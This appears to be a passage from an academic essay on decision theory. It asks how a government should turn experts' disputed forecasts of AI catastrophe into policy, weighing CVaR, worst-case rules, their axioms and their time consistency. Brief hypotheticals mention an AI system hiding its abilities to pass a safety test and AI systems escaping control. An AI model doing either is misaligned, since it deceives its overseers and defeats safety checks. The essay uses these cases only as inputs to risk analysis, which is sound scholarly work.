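Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, studied measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and always assign positive risk to a possible loss with no possible gain. They proved that the only time consistent ones are the exponential rule from the discussion of two-layer calculations, $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E[e^{\theta L}]$, and its limiting cases. The rule gives the expected loss at θ = 0 and approaches the largest possible loss as θ grows without limit. Only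 these two limits are coherent. CVaR is coherent and depends only on the distribution, so it is time consistent only at its extremes, where it equals one of these limits, and it can produce reversals at any moderate k.

Under the exponential rule, a policy that is better after every possible result is also better beforehand, because the average of $e^{\theta L}$ before the evidence is a weighted average of its values afterwards. The theorem was originally proved for an endless sequence of periods. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) showed that it already holds with two, so it applies even to a government that plans to revise its policy only once.

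When experts are reweighted, the "losses" in the theorem are their expected losses, so the result applies directly only when evidence changes the weights but not the forecasts. If the forecasts change too, even the highest-forecast rule can reverse. Suppose two equally weighted experts both put the risk at 20% and think an AI system is equally likely to pass or fail a safety test. One expects a risk of 5% after a pass and 35% after a fail. The other suspects that a system that passes is hiding its abilities, and expects 35% after a pass and 5% after a fail.

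With k = 2, or under the highest-forecast rule, the figure rises from 20% to 35% whatever the test result, while the plain average stays at 20%. In the running example, where restrictions are worthwhile above 30%, the government would let development continue before the test and impose restrictions after it.

### Paying to avoid information

In the example with four experts, a government that foresees reversing its choice has a reason to prevent the test. Without the test, it will carry out X, which it scores at 7%, and with the test, it will carry out Y, which it now scores at 9%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the government would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 2 to prevent even a free test.

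A government that minimises expected loss under fixed starting weights never has this reason to avoid free information. It could ignore the result and keep its original policy, and it will change that policy only when doing so lowers the expected loss, calculated with the same weights it uses now.

The test is harmful here only because the government cannot commit in advance to what it will do after seeing the result. If it could, its best plan would be to carry out X if A and B are right and Y if C and D are right. Under that plan, the four experts' forecasts are 0, 10, 3 and 3%, and the highest two average 6.5%. This is better than choosing X without a test, so the government would pay for the test instead of paying to avoid it. Gagne and Dayan note that inconsistency can make people abandon their resolutions or pay for expensive commitments to keep them. Whether inconsistency also makes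 CVaR irrational depends on the axioms in the next section.

### Committing to the first plan

If A and B are right, the government has to carry out X to keep to the 6.5% plan, even though Y would then score better at k = 2. X scores better only if the government lowers k below 1.8. In Gagne and Dayan's example, a decision-maker who reaches the second choice has to lower k from 10 to 1, considering all cases instead of the worst tenth, because the 10% chance of reaching that choice already made up the whole original tail.

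Committing to the original CVaR objective makes the right amount of caution depend on past luck. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) consider a journey with a 5% risk of death at each stage. A traveller who begins by considering the worst 30% of cases must consider the worst 26% after surviving one stage and the worst 22% after two. Survival makes the traveller more cautious because some of the bad cases in the original tail can no longer happen. A government that did the same would become more pessimistic after good news and less pessimistic after bad news. It would have to bind its successors to this policy, and would find it hard to explain to the public.

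Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that one can construct later risk measures that make a given plan consistent, provided no other policy is uniformly better. Their measures include only cases in which the plan does at least as well as the alternative. If A and B are right, that would mean defending X by using A's forecast of 0% and ignoring B's forecast of 10%. This consistency is a weak argument for a plan, because the measure is chosen to fit the plan.

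### Applying CVaR step by step

The government can instead work backwards, calculating the CVaR after each possible test result and then applying CVaR again to those figures. With four experts and k = 2, X has a CVaR of 10% or 4% after the test, and Y has 9% or 3%. Taking the worst half again gives 10% for X and 9% for Y, so the government chooses Y from the start and has no reason to change its mind.

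Reweighting at each step makes the forecast more pessimistic. Two steps with k = 2 can multiply an expert's weight by four, which is enough to give all the weight to the most pessimistic of the four experts, so a moderately cautious government ends up with the highest-forecast rule.

The same compounding affects outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, each with a probability of 10%, giving it an overall probability of 1%. Applying CVaR once with k = 5 raises this to 5%. If the government learns whether the first failure has happened before the second can occur, and applies CVaR at each step, each failure's probability rises to 50% and the catastrophe's reweighted probability is 25%. Only the timing of the information differs between the two calculations.

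Beiglböck and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem. The theorem covers measures that do not depend on when uncertainty is resolved. A measure that does depend on the timing can apply CVaR at every step and still be time consistent.

When Gagne and Dayan add a second choice to their example, a decision-maker who applies CVaR step by step to the worst tenth of cases accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. They also simulated an agent that could walk toward a reward of 3, at the risk of falling into lava and losing 15, or quit and lose 2. They tested three versions of the agent, all of which considered the worst 18% of cases. The version that committed to its first plan always headed for the reward. The version that recalculated from scratch set out for the reward but turned back if it slipped toward the lava. The version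 that applied CVaR step by step quit immediately.

Applying CVaR step by step can be less pessimistic than applying it once to the total risk. If a catastrophe can happen at either of two stages, with a 5% risk at each, k = 10 raises each risk to 50% and the total to 75%. Applying CVaR once to the total risk of 9.75% gives 97.5%. Compounding inflates the probability most when a disaster requires several unlikely events in a row, as in many accounts of AI catastrophe.

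*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) points out that even this method can leave a tie that leads to inconsistency. With the four experts, the plan "Y if A and B are right, X if C and D are right" also scores 9%, because the second case falls outside the worst half. But if C and D turn out to be right, Y is better than X. The government can avoid this by choosing a tied plan that will still be best after every result.

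According to *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, practitioners often prefer a simpler, time-inconsistent calculation because the step-by-step figure has no clear interpretation. A minister can understand "the average of the gloomiest fifth of forecasts" much more easily than a CVaR of CVaRs.

### Building a consistent set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, ask which sets of probabilities make the worst-case expected loss rule consistent. The set has to be "rectangular", meaning that combining any permitted belief about what the evidence will show with any permitted beliefs about what would follow each result always gives a member of the set. The government then updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule.

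The weights allowed by CVaR usually fail this condition. In the example with four experts, the government may put all the weight on A and B, and it may also put all the weight on B if the test discredits C and D. Combining the two gives B all the weight, but k = 2 allows only half. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one includes every possible weighting, so the result is again the highest-forecast rule.

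Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this enlargement as adding new experts to the panel. With the two experts who interpret a safety test in opposite ways, the enlarged panel would include someone who expects a 35% risk whether the result is a pass or a fail. The government would have to take an overall forecast of 35% seriously, although both real experts say 20%.

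Epstein and Schneider use an urn to show how evidence can reverse a cautious person's choice between two bets. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. The first bet wins if the ball is blue or green, so its chance of winning is exactly two thirds. The second wins if the ball is red or green. If the probability of blue could be anywhere from one sixth to one half, the second bet's chance of winning could be as low as one half, so a cautious person chooses the first. If this person then learns that the ball is not green, the first bet's chance could be as low as one third and the second's only as low as two fifths, so the person now prefers the second.

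Making the set rectangular removes the reversal but makes the second bet look better from the start. The enlarged set lets the probability of red reach five ninths, even though everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings, but they defend it for many models in economics and finance.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first message revealed whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. To build the right set, a government would need to know in advance which evidence about AI it will receive, and in what order.

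Hill proves a different kind of consistency for a method in which each expert states how confidently they hold their beliefs, and the group reaches a consensus by setting aside the less confident ones. When evidence arrives, the method discards probability distributions that made it too unlikely, with a more lenient threshold at higher levels of confidence, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. The group reaches the same beliefs whether it combines the experts' views before or after the update. A government using this method could still reverse its plans if it chose policies by the worst case, because the theorem concerns the group's beliefs and does not require the resulting sets of distributions to be rectangular.

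## Whether the axioms justify using the rule on disputed probabilities

Decision theorists often justify a rule by proving that only that rule satisfies a set of axioms, which are proposed conditions that reasonable choices should meet. To justify applying conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) to disputed AI forecasts this way, a government has to defend three claims: that it can be rational to judge a policy by its worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions, that the coherence axioms lead to exactly this kind of rule, and that the right set is the one CVaR uses. The third claim is the hardest to defend, because the proofs behind it assume that the decision-maker trusts the starting probabilities.

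### Ellsberg's urns and the worst-case rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls, each red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A player wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball from one of the urns. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, report that people typically don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No probability for urn B can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A whichever colour they bet on must think that black and red each have a less than even chance in urn B, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

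As Heal and Millner explain, Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone who obeys certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. People who prefer urn A do not act this way, so they must break at least one of the axioms.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) weaken the independence axiom. Under the usual version, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with any third option, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether you get the third option instead. They require this only when the third option has the same known odds whatever the truth turns out to be, because mixing uncertain options can protect against ignorance. For example, a player who tosses a coin to choose a colour in urn B has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

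They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that someone who is indifferent between two options will like a mixture of them at least as much. Their other axioms are more familiar:

- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Mixing in a small enough chance of something else does not reverse a strict preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall.

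They prove that a person satisfies all of these axioms if and only if the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. In terms of losses, this is the worst-case expected loss rule. The set is unique if we add the axiom that the person prefers at least one option to another.

We can apply this to the panel of ten by treating which expert is right as the unknown state. Each policy then has known odds of catastrophe in each state. Under the axioms, the government calculates the expected loss under each expert's forecast and takes the highest weighted average of these losses over some set of weights, which is what reweighting the experts does.

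Reweighting outcomes does not fit Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, because it is pessimistic even about known odds. With k = 5, a certain loss of 60 is better than a 20% chance of losing 100, which has a CVaR of 100. But if each prospect arises with only a 10% chance, with no loss otherwise, the CVaRs are 30 for the first and 10 for the second, so the order reverses. The axioms rule out this reversal. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva (2012) generalise Gilboa and Schmeidler's model to cover people who are drawn to certainty when they know the odds and also dislike not knowing them.

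### The case against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that preferring urn A is a mistake. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, takes its test of rationality from a later book by Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis without adding any information.

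One of their examples uses an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Before the draw, a player can pay 3 for a bet that wins 10 if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the player bets on black or red, again for a prize of 10.

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pay 3, then bet on red | 3.67 |
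| Pay 3, then bet on black | 0.33 |
| Do not pay, then bet on black | 3.33 |
| Do not pay, then bet on red | 0 |

A player who follows the worst-case rule and sticks to the plan will pay and then bet on red. If the price were 4, the player would refuse to pay and then bet on black. But by the time the player chooses a colour, the price is a sunk cost and the player can no longer win the yellow prize. The available bets and the information are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why the choice of colour should differ.

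A defender could answer that betting on red is part of a hedge, since red and yellow together have a known probability of two thirds. But the hedge has no purpose once the player knows that the ball isn't yellow. The player could reconsider at that point instead, but would then face the plan reversals and reasons to avoid information that also affect CVaR. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a third approach, which discards whichever beliefs would make the player abandon the plan. In this example, the player who paid would put the probability of red between one third and two thirds, and the player who did not would put it between zero and two thirds, although both have seen the same evidence.

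Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people prefer urn A because they are used to situations where someone else can manipulate the odds. That habit is a mistake in a fair experiment, but it may be sensible when a government consults experts. If a lobby helped to choose the panel, the government can justify being suspicious without any new axioms.

*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in a 2009 special issue with several replies, including one titled *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Nehring agrees that the existing literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He argues that a rational person should look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that such choices depend on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. In their *Rejoinder* (2009),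 Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

Bayesian consistency requires a government to keep using the probability it starts with, but gives it no reason to start with 16.3% rather than 10.8%, which is the pooled forecast when the two most pessimistic experts get half their usual weight. One government might reasonably find an occasional inconsistency easier to defend than an arbitrary starting point, and another might reasonably disagree. The worst-case rule therefore seems permissible, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not require anyone to use it.

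### What the coherence axioms leave open

Artzner and colleagues' four coherence axioms apply to a measure $R$ that assigns a number to each uncertain loss $L$ or $M$.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | $R(L)\le R(M)$ if $L\le M$ in every case | A loss that is never larger is not riskier |
| Cash additivity | $R(L+c)=R(L)+c$ | Adding a certain loss raises the risk by that amount |
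| Positive homogeneity | $R(tL)=tR(L)$ for $t>0$ | Doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | $R(L+M)\le R(L)+R(M)$ | Combining two losses creates no extra risk |

Value-at-risk violates subadditivity. Suppose two AI systems each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. At α = 0.95, each system's value-at-risk is zero, but the value-at-risk of the two together is 100, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, which is above the 5% threshold.

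The highest expected loss over a set of distributions satisfies all four axioms. Subadditivity holds because the distribution that maximizes the expected combined loss gives each part an expected loss no higher than that part's own maximum over the set.

Conversely, every coherent measure has this form. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof contains essentially the same result with the signs reversed, because they work with utility instead of loss. For each loss $L$, they find a distribution under which the expected value of $L$ is $R(L)$ and the expected value of any other loss $M$ is at most $R(M)$. $R(L)$ is therefore the highest expected value of $L$ over all these distributions. Their uncertainty aversion corresponds to subadditivity, and their weaker independence axiom corresponds to cash additivity and positive homogeneity.

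The axioms do not determine which distributions belong in the set. On the panel of ten, a set containing only equal weights gives 16.3%, and one containing every possible weighting gives 70%. A set containing only the most optimistic expert's view gives zero, and it is just as coherent. A government could therefore choose any figure from 0 to 70% and satisfy all four axioms.

### Axioms for CVaR's particular set

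Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, set out to explain what distinguishes CVaR from other coherent measures, using monotonicity and three other axioms. International banking rules had recently replaced value-at-risk with CVaR.

Law invariance requires that two losses with the same probability distribution have the same risk. Prudence requires that if a series of approximations converges to a loss, their risks do not converge to a value below the risk of that loss. "No reward for concentration" requires that there is some stress event such that, if any two losses are both at their largest when it happens, the risk of holding both equals the sum of their separate risks.

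CVaR satisfies this last axiom when the stress event has probability 1−α. The event then contains the worst 1−α share of cases for both losses. The CVaR of each loss and the CVaR of their total are all averages over that event, so the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the other two. For example, if loss of control and AI-designed diseases would both do the most damage in a world where AI is hard to control, a government's CVaR for the two together would be no lower than the sum of their separate CVaRs, even though they are different dangers.

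Wang and Zitikis prove that CVaR is the only risk measure that satisfies all four axioms, provided a sure loss of 1 is assigned a risk of 1. The axioms don't determine the tail level, so the theorem cannot help a government choose k. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (2021) calls their concentration axiom arguably quite strong and replaces it with a condition called concentration aversion.

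Prudence is important because it excludes ordinary expected loss. Consider a policy that brings a gain of *n* with probability 1/*n* and nothing otherwise. As *n* grows, the gain becomes so rare that the policy approaches one that does nothing, but its expected loss stays at −1. Prudence then requires the risk of doing nothing to be at most −1, whereas expected loss sets it at zero. CVaR satisfies prudence because it ignores sufficiently rare gains. Someone who supports AI development because of a small chance of enormous benefits has a direct reason to reject this axiom. If gains and losses have fixed limits, however, expected loss satisfies all four axioms.

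Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, derive CVaR differently. Their main axiom concerns two institutions that must each take on one of two losses, assigned by a fair coin. The coin toss adds risk because either institution could get the worse loss. The axiom requires that the two can remove this added risk, or come as close as they like to removing it, by agreeing on a payment that depends on the coin. CVaR satisfies the axiom because a suitable payment makes the value-at-risk of the two losses equal. An average of two CVaRs with different tail levels generally doesn't satisfy it, because each level requires a different payment.

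Several rules pass this test, including expected loss and the exponential rule, so Blier-Wong and colleagues need further axioms to separate them. Positive homogeneity and prudence lead to CVaR. The exponential rule follows from the condition that using a coin toss to mix each of two losses with the same third loss never changes their ranking. Among the monotone rules in this family, only expected loss satisfies both that condition and positive homogeneity. A government that chooses CVaR must therefore accept that an irrelevant coin toss can reverse its preferences.

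### Trusting the starting probabilities

Wang and Zitikis defend law invariance by arguing that it makes a risk measure more objective and lets analysts use statistical methods. This argument is reasonable for a bank that estimates its ten-day losses from plenty of price data. Blier-Wong and colleagues likewise state that their axioms apply to known distributions.

Ellsberg's urns show why law invariance is a problem when probabilities are disputed. If each colour has a reference probability of one half in both urns, bets on urn A and urn B have the same distribution, so law invariance requires the player to be indifferent between them. The theorems that single out CVaR therefore exclude the preference between urns that Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their axioms to allow. A government cannot use both sets of axioms to defend a single calculation without saying which probabilities it trusts.

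When the rule is applied to outcomes, law invariance means that only the pooled forecast matters, so a divided panel and a unanimous panel with the same pooled forecast must get the same figure. The axioms may still justify reweighting outcomes for a government that trusts the pooled forecast and dislikes catastrophe, but they can't justify it as a response to disagreement.

*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) weakens the connection by making uncertainty about models an input to the risk measure. It distinguishes three forms of law invariance. For the panel, a natural weaker condition would treat two losses as equally risky only if every expert gives them the same distribution. The divided and unanimous panels could then get different figures.

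### Whether the assumption is easier to accept for experts

When a government reweights experts, the "outcomes" in the axioms are the experts' expected losses, and the reference probabilities are their starting weights. With ten equally weighted experts, law invariance requires the risk figure to stay the same if two experts swap forecasts. This looks like a principle of equal treatment, and a government can accept it without believing that each expert has exactly a one-tenth chance of being right. It is less attractive if some experts rely on the same argument.

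But equal treatment of ten experts is not enough to reach CVaR. Wang and Zitikis assume that the reference probabilities can be divided as finely as we like, which they say is important for their main results. On the panel, the smallest possible share is one tenth. Suppose the stress event is "one of the two experts with the highest expected losses is right". The concentration axiom makes the measure additive, and so linear, whenever the same two experts give the highest losses. Equal treatment means that these two have equal weights, and so do the other eight. The reweighted probability can therefore be any figure of the form

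$$a\times 60\%+(1-a)\times 5.4\%,\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

where 60% is the average of the two highest forecasts and 5.4% is the average of the rest. CVaR with k = 5 is the case $a=1$, and the pooled forecast is $a=0.2$. The axioms even allow $a=0$, which ignores the two gloomiest experts. Prudence does not help to narrow the range, because there are no very rare events on a panel of ten.

Adding subadditivity rules out values of $a$ below 0.2, because each of the most pessimistic experts must then have at least as much weight as each of the others. The remaining rules are mixtures of the pooled forecast and CVaR. An equal mixture, for example, gives a probability of 38% and leaves each of the eight less pessimistic experts with 5% of the weight. A government that objects that CVaR ignores the less pessimistic experts could use such a mixture without breaking any of these axioms.

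The government could make the probabilities divisible by adding a random device, such as a finely marked spinner. Law invariance would then have to cover the spinner too, so a one-tenth chance on the spinner would count the same as a starting weight of one tenth on an expert, even though the government knows the spinner's odds and chose the weight for convenience. Someone who prefers urn A to urn B should reject this for the same reason. So law invariance is easier to accept for experts only in a limited form, and that form is too weak to single out CVaR.

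### Risk measures as pools of opinion

Amarante and Ghossoub (2021), in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures*, connect risk measures with expert opinions more directly. They study rankings that depend only on the experts' assessments, and show when such a ranking is a generalised average of those opinions. This average uses a "capacity", which gives each group of experts a number between 0 and 1. Unlike a set of weights, a capacity can give a group more or less than the sum of its members' numbers.

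For CVaR, the capacity of a group with starting weight $W$ is the smaller of $kW$ and 1. We add experts to the group one at a time, starting with the highest forecast, and give each a weight equal to the increase in the group's capacity. With k = 5, the expert at 70% raises the capacity from 0 to 0.5 and the expert at 50% raises it to 1, so each gets half of the weight. The others add nothing, and the weighted average is again 60%. Amarante and Ghossoub consider the special case of equally reliable experts, where the natural capacity depends only on the number of experts in the group.

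They show that all coherent risk measures are non-linear pools of this kind, and so is value-at-risk, which is not coherent. This result makes it natural to interpret CVaR as a way to combine opinions, but does not show that CVaR combines them well. The experts in such a pool can also be invented. We can turn any worst-case rule into a pool by inventing an expert for each distribution in its set and giving every group, however small, a capacity of 1. Reweighting the panel's outcomes with k = 5 then amounts to adopting the forecast of an invented expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 81.6%.

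### Smooth ambiguity and mixtures of worst and best cases

The smooth ambiguity model avoids CVaR's sharp cutoff between experts who count and experts who don't. But it also depends on the starting weights, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein direct their criticism at it too. Some versions also break cash additivity, which can change the policy. With the square function used earlier, continued development scores 28.2 on the panel, while restrictions that halve the risk and cost 15 score 25.9, so the government restricts. If it instead scored the halved risk alone and then added the 15, the total would be 29.1, and it would let development continue.

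Another rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weight *h* on the worst. If all ten forecasts are credible, continued development scores 70*h* and restrictions score 15 + 35*h*, so the government restricts when *h* is above about 0.43. The most optimistic expert's forecast affects the result, which CVaR often prevents, but the eight forecasts between the extremes have no effect. The rule also violates uncertainty aversion, so a government that considers two policies equally good could prefer either one to a mixture of them.

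### Confidence that depends on the stakes

Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, identifies a kind of disagreement that pooling cannot detect. Two central bankers both think there is a 9% chance that an interest rate rise will have only a limited effect on both jobs and housing. The labour specialist multiplies 90% for jobs by 10% for housing, while the housing specialist multiplies 10% for jobs by 90% for housing. Any weighted average of their answers is 9%, even though they disagree sharply about the probabilities for jobs and for housing.

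AI forecasts could have the same hidden problem. Suppose a specialist in AI capabilities thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will become extremely capable and a 10% chance that such systems would escape control. A specialist in AI control puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Both put the probability of catastrophe at 9%, so reweighting them gives 9% for every k. Using each specialist's estimate for their own field would give 81%.

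Hill's method can give more weight to experts on the subjects they know best. It represents a person's beliefs as nested sets of probability distributions. The smallest set reflects everything the person believes, including tentative judgements, and larger sets reflect only the judgements held with more confidence. More important decisions require more confidence, and so use a larger set.

In CVaR's terms, k would rise with the stakes, which many people may find sensible. But if officials think nothing could matter more than human extinction, they may use the largest set every time. A worst-case rule would then bring them back to the most pessimistic credible forecast.

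### Belief and Plausibility on the panel

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts how much they know as well as what they expect. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star at one third, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. "Belief", the strength of the evidence for a star, is one sixth. "Plausibility", one minus the strength of the evidence against a star, is four sixths.

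Lohn describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean either (0.25, 0.75, 0) or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Plausibility, the sum of the first and third numbers, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. The panel's forecasts don't contain this information, so no choice of k can recover it.

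To see what the method does to the panel, suppose that each expert is 30% reliable, a figure that Lohn uses as an illustration. An expert with forecast $p_j$ then has certainties of $0.3p_j$ and $0.3(1-p_j)$, with 0.7 left for ignorance. If the experts are independent, we can combine all ten by multiplying:

$$\text{For catastrophe}=\prod_j(0.7+0.3p_j)-0.7^{10}=0.025$$

$$\text{Against catastrophe}=\prod_j(1-0.3p_j)-0.7^{10}=0.560$$

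Shared ignorance is $0.7^{10}$, or 0.028. The remaining 0.386 is conflict, where at least one expert is certain of catastrophe and another is certain of safety. Lohn presents two ways to handle the conflict. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the other numbers to sum to 1. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Yager's rule | 2.5% | 44.0% |

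Lohn's main aim is to describe and communicate risk better. If a government nevertheless used Plausibility as its probability, its policy would depend on whether it used Yager's rule or Dempster's. Under Yager's rule, halving every forecast lowers Plausibility from 44.0% to 25.3%, so restrictions that cost 15 are slightly better than continuing development. Under Dempster's rule, Plausibility falls from 8.7% to 5.0%, and development continues.

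Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining evidence can give strange and varied results. For instance, if the experts were fully reliable, the one who says zero would bring both numbers to zero under Dempster's rule. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but AI experts often read the same research. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average, for shared evidence. Lohn also recommends two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. These would still be useful to a government that goes on to reweight the experts.

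### The objection that the forecasts are too unreliable

All of these rules need probability estimates from experts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no comparable past cases of AI causing human extinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a similarly reliable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that anyone's judgement on this question is better than anyone else's.

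They also argue that a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability and reports it, and another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another.

This problem has little effect on the panel's figures. Raising every forecast below 1% to 1% increases the pooled forecast from 16.3% to 16.5% and leaves the reweighted figure at k = 5 unchanged. The panel's result depends on whether 50% and 70% are sensible answers, and the track records from the 2022 tournament don't help us judge that either.

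A bias shared by all the forecasts would be a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it, and partly because a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety. If every forecast on the panel were five times too high, the correct figure at k = 5 would be 12% instead of 60%, and restrictions would no longer be worthwhile. Reweighting cannot correct this bias because it can only make the government more pessimistic.

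Unreliable probabilities are a reason to consider a wider range of probabilities, both lower and higher, but they do not by themselves imply an aversion to uncertainty. A defender of the worst-case rule could reply that unreliability is the reason for having the rule, and Gilboa and Schmeidler do start from a person who has too little information to settle on one distribution. But they also assume that this person is averse to uncertainty.

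Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. In the running example, the last condition would exclude any measure with a net cost when the probability of catastrophe is zero. A measure that cost 1 and halved the risk would fail, although it would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The most optimistic forecast would be enough to rule out a costly precaution, much as the most pessimistic one is enough to require it under the highest-forecast rule. A reader commenting below the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

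Their answer depends partly on the view that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a serious objection to using k = 5 on the panel, where two experts out of ten would determine the probability behind a costly restriction. The objection is less persuasive if the catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to take the risk, because they too could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.
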